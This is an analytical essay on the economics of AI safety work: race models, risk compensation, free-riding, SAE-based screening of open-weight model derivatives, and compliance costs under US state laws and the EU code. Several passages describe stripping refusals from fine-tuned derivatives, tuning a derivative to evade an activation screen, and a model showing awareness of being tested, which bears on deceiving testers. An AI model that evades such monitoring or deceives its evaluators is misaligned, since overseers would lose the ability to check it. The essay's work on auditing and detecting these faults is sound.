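Formal models of competition mostly leave out fixed costs. In the best-known early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

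Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

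s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Information makes things worse here. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that its rival is close behind, cuts more corners.

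In this model, safety slows teams down on every project but doesn't cost them money. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider tools that reduce this slowdown, but the formula is easy to extend to them. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by t instead of 1, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(t·e·n). Halving t removes the risk for the two uninformed teams and lowers it from 80% to 60% for five. A fixed-cost tool would help in this way only if it saved time, and not just money, on each project.

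Jensen and colleagues include money, though only for computing. Each developer buys computing at a price per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Their equations for performance p and safety s (the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster) are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for each purpose. A, B, α and β describe how productive that computing is, and θ is the strength of the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable model is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

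Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. This multiplies s, the odds of safety, by 2^(α − θβ), so the odds rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 29% if θ is 2. In general, cheaper computing makes identical developers safer only if θ is less than α/β. This matters for interpretability because cheaper computing lowers the cost of training both SAEs and the next model. Jensen and colleagues found these equilibria numerically, without a general proof.

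The model summarized in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* has no fixed cost of safety and doesn't let developers enter or leave the market. It does suggest that in a very uneven market, where one developer has an overwhelming advantage, that developer can put more into safety because it has less need to race. According to the summary, a small advantage can be especially bad, since developers who are behind may give up safety to catch up.

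### When safer models lead to bigger risks

Cheap interpretability could lead developers to take more risks, which would cancel part of its benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers, for example, may go faster when their cars have better brakes. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model with one AI laboratory and no race. The laboratory chooses a capability level C after other people have done an amount S of safety work. Its AI avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), and a safe AI is worth C + k to the laboratory, where k is how much better the laboratory considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory does best by choosing C = S − k, or by building no AI if S − k is negative.

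If k is 0, doubling safety work (S) leads the laboratory to double capability (C), and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If k is 1, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. When S is 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. When S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%. But if the laboratory can't raise capability above 1, increasing S from 2 to 4 improves the chance from 61% to 78%.

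In this model, safety costs the laboratory nothing, much like a tool that someone else has paid for and published. The post distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which a laboratory does less safety work of its own because outsiders have done some. Published interpretability tools could cause both.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar result in a model with several competing developers. Competition can cancel the benefit of a shared safety breakthrough, unless more performance is already too expensive for the developers. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are reckless, since they already pursue as much performance as they can afford.

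A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought that developers weren't holding back much, and the post's author largely agreed but expected this to change as AI became more dangerous. That change may have begun. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If companies do slow down out of concern for safety, a tool that eases that concern could lead them to speed up again.

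A developer that trusts an unreliable tool too much could be worse off than with no tool. In the model with k at 1, suppose the laboratory concludes from a clean reading that S is 4 when it is still 2. The laboratory then chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. Today's tools carry this risk because a clean reading from them is weak evidence.

Other models give less pessimistic results. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects all later AI models, which makes it more like a fixed cost, although developers also use 5% of their computing power for it throughout. If this research became a quarter more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, however, developers speed up, so the risk falls only to 66% and they lose about a quarter of the gain. In Gan's other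 cases they lose up to about a third. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario, so the share lost is more informative than the level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can encourage restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance capability while a safety threshold rises steadily at no cost to them, and both are in danger whenever the leader's capability is above the threshold. If safety advances quickly, firms lose less by keeping pace with it, so mutual restraint is easier to sustain. But even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can, two firms that each expect the other to race may still race when the danger is low enough.

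### Small developers and free-riders

A large fixed cost favours developers with many models. At $280,000 per release, a company that releases twenty models during the tool's useful life gains $5.6 million from a $1 million tool. A company that releases only two gains $560,000, which is less than the tool costs. A small company probably also has less to lose from a scandal, which lowers L and makes the tool worth even less to it. Small developers might therefore go without the tool, while the largest one checks its models thoroughly. Redwood Research makes a related point that well-meaning developers in a hurry can give up more for safety when they are further ahead.

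The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a less optimistic view of large developers. It cites theory and studies of other industries suggesting that firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when fixed costs are high, each extra unit is cheap to produce and products become more valuable as more people use them. But it notes that direct studies of safety spending in AI are lacking.

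Sharing a tool would solve the small developers' problem but encourage free-riding. Suppose ten companies with two releases each could all use the same $1 million tool. Together they would gain $5.6 million, but no company would gain enough to build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so. Free-riding is worst when the repeat share is low, which is also when sharing would make interpretability cheap for the whole industry. With a repeat share of 0.4, however, refitting somebody else's tool costs more than the $300,000 it saves, so publishing it gives competitors almost nothing except the method.

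*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts this problem throughout exploratory safety research, where the costs are upfront and the results spread easily. It suggests that a single insurer covering all developers might do the research itself, because it would keep most of the benefit.

Developers can also lose part of the benefit to their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a model provider that pays for safety training once and several competing companies that build products on the result. The companies can add their own training, which helps only them. The provider negotiates its fees after it has paid for the safety training. Those fees don't return the full value of the added safety, so the provider may invest too little. For example, if a $1 million improvement saved customers $1.5 million and the provider could recover half of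 that, it would lose $250,000. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes.

Publishing can also benefit the developer directly. *Position* (2025) proposes that leading developers release a small open model alongside each large one, and argues that the interpretability tools outsiders build for the small model will help the developer interpret the large one. The saving depends on how well the tools transfer between the two. In the small Pythia models, starting from a smaller model's SAE reduced the computing needed by 30 to 50%, so the developer would still have to pay for much of the work.

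### Commercial reasons to look inside

Developers have less reason to free-ride if interpretability earns them money. Amodei argues that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. He adds that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such markets, and told competitors who didn't like this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

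This gives developers a good reason to build tools but little reason to share them, since the advantage lasts only while competitors lack them. The advantage also depends on the explanations being true. An NLA that invents details about the text it is reading could give a rejected borrower a fluent but false reason.

Tools can also pay for themselves during development. Besides reading a latent, developers can strengthen or weaken it to change how a model behaves. Anthropic showed this publicly with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened the latent for it. The NLA helped Anthropic trace Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer in the wrong language to faulty training data. In the example with a repeat share of 0.4, refitting a tool costs $420,000. If the tool also saved $200,000 of engineers' time per model, the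 total benefit would be $500,000 and refitting would be worthwhile. The safety benefit would then have to justify only the remaining $220,000.

The risk is that developers use the tools mainly for faults that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that competition already encourages companies to fix frequent errors such as invented facts, because a more reliable product sells better. Competition gives them no such incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. A suite of SAEs built to make a chatbot more polite might include the latents that matter for deception, but its owner would have no commercial reason to look for them.

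### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers have released a fair number of interpretability tools for open-weight models. Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team have released large suites for their own models, and Anthropic has released NLAs for several models made by other companies. For their closed models, developers have mostly published methods and results, as OpenAI did for its SAEs on GPT-4 and Google for its Gemini probes.

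Something other than free-riding could explain this difference. An SAE for a closed model is of little use to anyone who can't record the model's activations, and an NLA for Claude is an altered copy of Claude, so releasing it would give away the model. Publishing a suite for an open-weight model gives competitors little advantage, because they can't easily use it on their own models. The pattern would look much the same whether developers were generous or merely careful. A tool that worked on every company's models would be a better test of their motives.

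Developers' record on testing suggests that they would rather spend money than time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites news reports from 2024 and 2025 of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. Anthropic has since used its NLA before releases, but it does so voluntarily and could stop. The White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, won't necessarily change that because, as Gan points out, it doesn't limit how fast they develop new models.

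## Auditing open-weight models and their derivatives

A developer that keeps its model closed can check each version before customers use it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of other people can make and share their own versions, and usually nobody pays to have them checked. Making interpretability a fixed cost could save more here than anywhere else, because tools built for the original might also work on the versions made from it.

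### How many derivatives there are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, including 1.1 million added in 2025. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, 85.6% of the models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models, so auditing only those would cover nearly all downloads. But a rarely downloaded model can still do harm if one of its few users deliberately misuses it.

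Derivatives are concentrated on a few developers' models. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, puts the Qwen total at more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Part of the gap may come from definitions. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* adds that Hugging Face's figures don't cover Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope.

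An undated table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, gives slightly lower totals but also shows how many base models they come from:

| Developer | Derivatives | Base models | Average per base | Share that are adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 271 | 497 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 | 52% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 72 | 539 | 34% |
| Mistral AI | 13,554 | 55 | 246 | 44% |
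| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 68 | 109 | 28% |

An adapter is a small file of changes to the base model's parameters, so an auditor who already has the base model only needs to download the adapter.

Individual models differ widely from the averages. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found 3,353 fine-tuned versions and adapters of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B alone. Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 models back to one of IBM's Granite models. Only 18 came directly from it, and the family spanned five generations. About 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

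Popular models also stay in use for a long time. theCUBE Research reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year. A tool for a popular open model might therefore recover its cost over several years, even if the developer has moved on to newer models.

### What model cards say about safety

People who download a model mostly rely on its model card, the page where its maker describes it. Erfan and colleagues used software to extract information from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and found a safety-risk assessment for only 9.76%. Han and Takahashi found safety information on the cards of 147 of 2,688 derivatives of four small models (5.5%), 324 of 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B (9.7%) and 12 of 132 derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B (9.1%). They examined only cards that contained certain keywords, so they may have missed some safety information.

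Safety information is more common for the most popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found it for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded. But it is often a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested the model. Makers also copy each other's warnings. In July 2024, about 64,000 model cards had a section on risks, but *RiskRAG* (2025) found only 2,672 distinct versions. A section copied from the original model's card doesn't describe what fine-tuning changed.

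Even a specific model card can be a poor guide to a model's safety, so somebody has to examine the models themselves. Han and Takahashi tested eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, including seven derivatives and the original model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. On tests of harmful requests, the eight scored an average of 4.9 points out of 100 lower than Meta's instruction-following version. One of the worst was an adapter trained on a content-safety dataset, which scored 14.2 points lower even though its card mentioned safety. Another model scored only 1.9 points lower, although its maker stated on the card that its refusals had been removed. The researchers instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage.

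### A way to screen derivatives

Interpretability tools could help auditors decide which derivatives to examine closely. The developer of a base model, or a public body, would train SAEs for the model, label their latents, and pick a few dozen that matter for safety, such as those active when the model refuses a request. It would also record the model's activations on a fixed set of test texts. It would pay for this work once per base model.

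A checker would then run each derivative on the same texts. At several layers, the checker would measure how far the activations had moved, how much worse the old SAEs reconstructed them, and how the chosen latents had changed. Almost any fine-tuning changes something, so the checker also needs to know how much change is normal. One simple measure is

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is how often a latent is active in this derivative, μ is the average rate across comparable derivatives of the same base, and σ is the standard deviation of those rates, which measures how much they vary. Suppose a refusal latent is active on 40% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A derivative in which it is active on only 15% has z = −5, and the checker would send it for full testing.

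Comparing a derivative with its siblings as well as its base is probably better than comparing it with the base alone. Laufer and colleagues compared models' published descriptions and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. They did not compare activations, but people who fine-tune models for similar purposes may well change them in similar ways.

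The checker should choose the latents before looking at the results. The lean suite for Gemma 2 9B would have 2.4 million latents. If z followed a normal distribution, about 150 of them would be above 4 or below −4 by chance in each derivative. With a list of 50 latents, chance would push at least one past those limits in only about one derivative in 300.

Running a 9-billion-parameter derivative on 5 million tokens costs about 20 cents in computing, and roughly double that with an SAE at every layer.

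### An example with 10,000 derivatives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three popular base models have 10,000 derivatives in total, 100 of which have a serious fault. A full test costs $100,000, as in the earlier break-even example, and finds 80% of the faults in the models tested. The tools for the three base models cost $400,000, including a year of one researcher's time. Screening costs $10 per derivative, including storage and failed runs. The checker then sends the 200 most unusual derivatives (2%) for a full test.

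| Method | Total cost | Faults found | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of every derivative | $1 billion | 80 | $12.5 million |
| Screen that flags 60 of the 100 faulty models | $20.5 million | 48 | $427,000 |
| Screen that flags 20 | $20.5 million | 16 | $1.3 million |
| Screen that flags 2, no better than chance | $20.5 million | 1.6 | $12.8 million |

The good screen finds more than half as many faults as testing everything, for about 2% of the money. The useless screen costs slightly more per fault than testing everything, because it just picks 200 models at random. Nearly all the money goes on full tests, so it's worth spending more on better tools. Doubling the $400,000 spent on tools would lower the cost per fault if it added just two more faulty models to the 200.

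The good screen still misses 32 faults. Full testing would find them, but it would cost another $980 million, or about $31 million per fault. Screening is the better choice if a missed fault does less than $31 million of harm on average. Most altered chatbots could hardly do that much damage, but one that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more.

Measuring how many faults a screen misses is also hard. After the good screen, 40 faulty models remain among the 9,800 it passed. Fully testing a random 100 of the 9,800 would cost $10 million and have only about a 28% chance of finding any fault. It would be cheaper to plant faults in copies of the base model and run the screen on them, although real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

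Instead of screening derivatives or testing them in full, a checker can run standard prompts on them. Han and Takahashi ran 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks and had other models grade the answers. If that costs $20 per derivative (an assumed figure), testing all 10,000 costs $200,000, less than the $500,000 for the tools and the screening. So a checker should probably run standard prompts on every derivative anyway. It would then read activations to find faults that the prompts rarely bring out, such as behaviour that appears once in thousands of replies.

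### Tools for the most popular bases

The suites that Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team have released cover many of the models that people most often modify. McDougall and colleagues recommend using Gemma Scope 2 at just four depths for most purposes, which would further reduce the work of screening. They also direct users to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up an SAE's latents and see what activates them. A shared site like this makes a model easier to interpret.

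Developers don't always update their suites when they release new models. *Qwen-Scope* covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but people are now building on Qwen3.8. A volunteer suite, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope*, has an SAE for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Its maker trained each SAE on 110 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for most SAEs in the first Gemma Scope. By the same rule of thumb, the whole suite took about 16 GPU-hours, or $50 of computing.

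The suite of SAEs would be of limited use to a safety auditor because all of its training text concerned coding. Its maker wanted to train a small model that drafts text for the large one to check, which speeds up text generation. An earlier version of the suite, trained on only 50 million tokens, did better than the final version on the model's written reasoning, so the extra training on code seems to have made the SAEs narrower.

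Another volunteer trained an SAE, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, on 200 million tokens of educational web text, and used it to help train the model to solve maths problems. Two common software libraries didn't support Qwen3.5's architecture, so the volunteer had to work around them. The SAE has 40,960 latents, but its published catalogue covers only 25, chosen because they respond to words such as "however" and "maybe". A safety auditor who used this SAE would have to label most of the latents themselves.

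### Detecting what fine-tuning changed

A screen can show that a derivative is unusual, but not what its maker did to it. Researchers have developed several methods for identifying the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves readable signs in the difference between a model's activations before and after the training. This is encouraging for screening because a checker already has both sets of activations and doesn't need a new dictionary.

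A crosscoder trained on the base and the derivative gives more detail. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken note that it tends to miss latents that exist in only one model, because its training favors latents that reduce the error for both. This is a particular problem for derivatives, which may differ from the base in only a few ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find such small changes and proposes a version designed to find them. At the $10 per layer estimated earlier, training one for a single layer of each of the 200 flagged derivatives would cost $2,000, and clearing even one derivative would save a $100,000 test.

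AI agents could do some of the remaining work. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent receives the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to check whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether any bad behaviour spreads beyond one subject. But outsiders often can't supply the training data. Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for only 39% of the models they examined. The method is better suited to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can see the training data they upload.

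### Where screening can fail

A dangerous derivative can seem normal if an auditor checks too few layers. Han and Takahashi compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in several base models and their derivatives. For Qwen3.5-27B they measured it at layer 28, where one derivative, called Jailbreak, matched the original perfectly. Its maker had changed only layers 48 to 63, all after the layer measured. An SAE about 85% of the way through the model would have been in the altered part, and that is one of the four depths Google DeepMind recommends for Gemma.

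Quantised copies could cause false alarms. Simple rounding to 4 bits can disturb most latents, so a copy that has only been compressed could look more suspicious than a model with its refusals removed. The checker would therefore have to compare 4-bit copies only with other 4-bit copies. Compressed copies are multiplying quickly. According to theCUBE Research, the number of models in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, grew by 464%.

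Heavy retraining may also change a model so much that tools trained on the original no longer work well on it. If an SAE reconstructs a derivative's activations badly, the checker should record the derivative as unscreened, not as clean. Screening it would then require more SAE training, so the cost would again be per model.

Google DeepMind's newest suite of interpretability tools covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team's covers models with up to 35 billion. The largest Chinese open models released each month in early 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads, so the gap makes little difference to most users. But the largest models are generally the most capable, so a fault in one could do more harm.

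Holding a large model in memory may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 30 billion for each token, with 60 layers and activations 7,000 numbers long. By the earlier formula, a lean suite would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000. But all trillion parameters have to be in memory, which takes a dozen or more GPUs at once and engineers who can make them work together.

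People who want to get past the screen can also download the same public tools and adjust a derivative until it looks normal. A checker can keep the test texts and the list of latents secret, but then other people can't verify the results.

### Who can act on a finding

Even if a checker finds a dangerous derivative, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and the original developer often has no legal power over them. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models have permissive licences, which put almost no limits on use. Developers also usually can't see how people use their models.

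Others still have some control. Hugging Face can remove a model or put a warning on its page, a cloud provider can decline to run it, and a company can refuse to buy a product that relies on it. These measures protect people who would have used the model without knowing about the fault. They don't stop a determined criminal who has already saved a copy, but such criminals are probably far fewer.

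A company that controls the fine-tuning process can build safety checks into it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and found a safety evaluation in the service's logs. On average, the resulting models gave less harmful answers than the original, whereas fine-tuning had made open models more harmful. But companies that host models don't always use the control they have. The non-profit AI Forensics found tools for making sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face and criticised the site's safeguards, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

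A host could also offer a repair. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety direction once from Meta's instruction-following version of Llama-3.2-1B and turned it into a small patch that anyone can attach to its derivatives without further training. The patch raised the eight versions' average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost, so work on one base benefited many derivatives. With Qwen models, the patch did more damage to their general ability or their willingness to answer harmless questions. Han and Takahashi don't claim that it would withstand a deliberate attack, and anyone with the parameters can remove it. The technique can also make models less safe, since people use similar directions to strip refusals out of them.

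### Who should pay

People add roughly 71,000 Qwen derivatives a year, so screening each new one at $10 would cost about $700,000 a year. Full tests of 2% of them would cost another $140 million. A charity or a government could easily afford the screening, but it is harder to decide who should pay for the full tests.

Developers are the natural funders of the tools, since they know their own models best. But they have little reason to pay for testing derivatives made by others, because the tests earn them no direct income and could bring bad publicity.

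Cloud providers earn money whenever customers use a model, and they need to test only the models they offer. If a provider offered 500 derivatives and the screen flagged 2% of them, testing those ten would cost $1 million. Large buyers could also share the cost. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face. If 150 companies each paid $10,000 a year, they would cover the screening of new Qwen derivatives twice over, and all of them could use the results.

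Some derivatives are not sold, including many that hobbyists make and share for free. Charging the makers for a check would probably drive them to another site. It makes more sense to use public money, both to fully test the most worrying derivatives and to provide tools that no developer does. Volunteers can train SAEs cheaply, as the $50 suite for Qwen3.8-27B shows, but they train them for their own purposes. A modest grant could pay to train the same SAEs on broader text and label the latents that matter for safety.

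## What regulators can require at these costs

A legal requirement for a safety check is useful if the check exists, someone other than the developer can verify the result, and the companies bound by the law can afford it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have rules that cover developers of the most advanced models or soon will. None of these rules requires a developer to use interpretability, but they differ in how often a developer must pay to comply.

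### What each law makes a developer pay for

California was the first of the three states to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework, its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. For each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

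New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, ended up close to California's law. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final version does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected to the whole bill, not just the audit, saying it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

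Illinois kept an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and to assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, so the audit is a yearly cost per company, however many models the company releases.

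The EU's AI Act requires more for each model. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code requires signatories to write a framework, reassess it at least once a year, and complete a full risk assessment and report before each model goes on the market. One report can cover several models if their assessments make sense only together.

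| Rules | Mainly once | On a schedule | With each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Writing the framework | Yearly review, quarterly risk summaries | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Writing the framework | As in California, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Transparency report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Writing the framework | As in New York, plus an independent audit | Transparency report |
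| EU code | Writing the framework | Yearly reassessment, half-yearly report updates for the most capable models | Full risk assessment, outside evaluation and report, with relief for similar models |

The state laws largely let the developer set the cost per model. It has to summarise the assessments its framework calls for, but it decides how thorough they are.

### How interpretability could become compulsory anyway

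A developer that promised in its framework to read each model's activations before release would have to keep the promise. In Illinois an auditor would check, and breaking the promise could cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That gives a cautious company a reason not to make the promise. The frameworks must also describe how developers incorporate national and international standards, so if a standards body adopted one for interpretability, developers would at least have to address it.

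The EU code leaves more room to require interpretability. Signatories must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues' examples include benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but not interpretability. The appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, come closer by giving evaluators access to activations "as appropriate" and calling for techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Anthropic's NLA is an obvious candidate, since it produced text about being tested when Claude Opus 4.6 had written nothing of the kind. If the EU's AI Office came to regard such readings as state of the art, signatories would arguably have to use them.

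### One assessment for several models

The code also lets a developer repeat less of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. This is normally a model that has passed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. A model released before the code came out in July 2025 can also be used, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The developer also has to know the reference model well, a condition the code treats as met if the developer built the model.

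The comparison then has three parts, which the developer repeats for each type of risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Minor increases are allowed if they add no material risk.
- There are no known differences in the two models' capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

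A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

This helps with smaller versions, compressed copies and modest updates, but not with a new flagship, which is meant to score higher than the last one. Interpretability tools seem to have the same limitation. An SAE can be carried over from a base model to its chat version at little cost, but probably needs more than half of its training repeated for the next generation. Both the legal relief and the technical saving are therefore smallest for new flagships, the models that regulators worry about most.

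The weak point in the test is the word "known". Two models can score equally on tests of ability even if only one of them tends to lie, and a developer that hasn't looked for such a difference doesn't know about it. The AI Office could ask developers to compare the two models' activations before they claim the exemption. A crosscoder for two 8-billion-parameter models takes less than $10 of computing per layer. Even at a thousand times that price, one layer would cost less than $10,000, and the developer would save the price of an outside evaluation. Crosscoders miss some differences, so a comparison that finds none should count as only one piece of evidence. But the rule wouldn't need a pass mark for safety, because an unexplained difference would send the model back for the full assessment.

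### What compliance costs, and for whom

No government seems to have published an estimate of what a leading developer will pay to comply with any of these rules. The European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act in 2021, but its proposal then covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. For a typical system worth €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

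A quality management system is a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A system that costs €330,000 would take 16.5% of a year's revenue from a company that sells €2 million worth of software, and less than 0.1% from one that sells €500 million worth.

Data protection law offers some evidence of how compliance costs vary with business size. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general estimated that complying with the state's new privacy law would initially cost about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and about $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a business with ten employees, but $1,000 for one with 2,000.

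Such costs can also change who wins customers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so vendor concentration rose 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising vendors. Fixed costs may not be the whole explanation, since nervous website owners might trust large vendors more.

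Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies. All three states use the $500 million threshold, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The table compares that threshold with the costs estimated earlier and with a company with $20 million in revenue.

| Check | Cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
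| Routine outside test of one model (invented) | $136,000 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Lean suite of SAEs for a model that cost $500 million to train | $1 million | 0.2% | 5% |
| Salaries for an embedded team of six, for a year | $1.8 million | 0.4% | 9% |
| Two-month investigation, by METR's estimate | Over $10 million | Over 2% | Over 50% |

Any company above the threshold could afford the first three, even if it had to pay for the SAEs again with every flagship, but it might choose not to spend the money. If a law required a $10 million investigation but capped the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, a company that cared only about money would pay the penalty.

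The case in the last column is plausible. A start-up with billions from investors could train a frontier model long before it sold much, and the state laws would not require it to have a framework or an audit. The threshold measures a company's ability to pay, which is only loosely related to how dangerous its models are. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws.

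The EU's threshold has the opposite problem. It depends on training compute, so it can apply to a small company with a powerful model. The code softens this by letting small and medium-sized companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help. But computing gets cheaper every year, which makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they urge the Commission to update the threshold.

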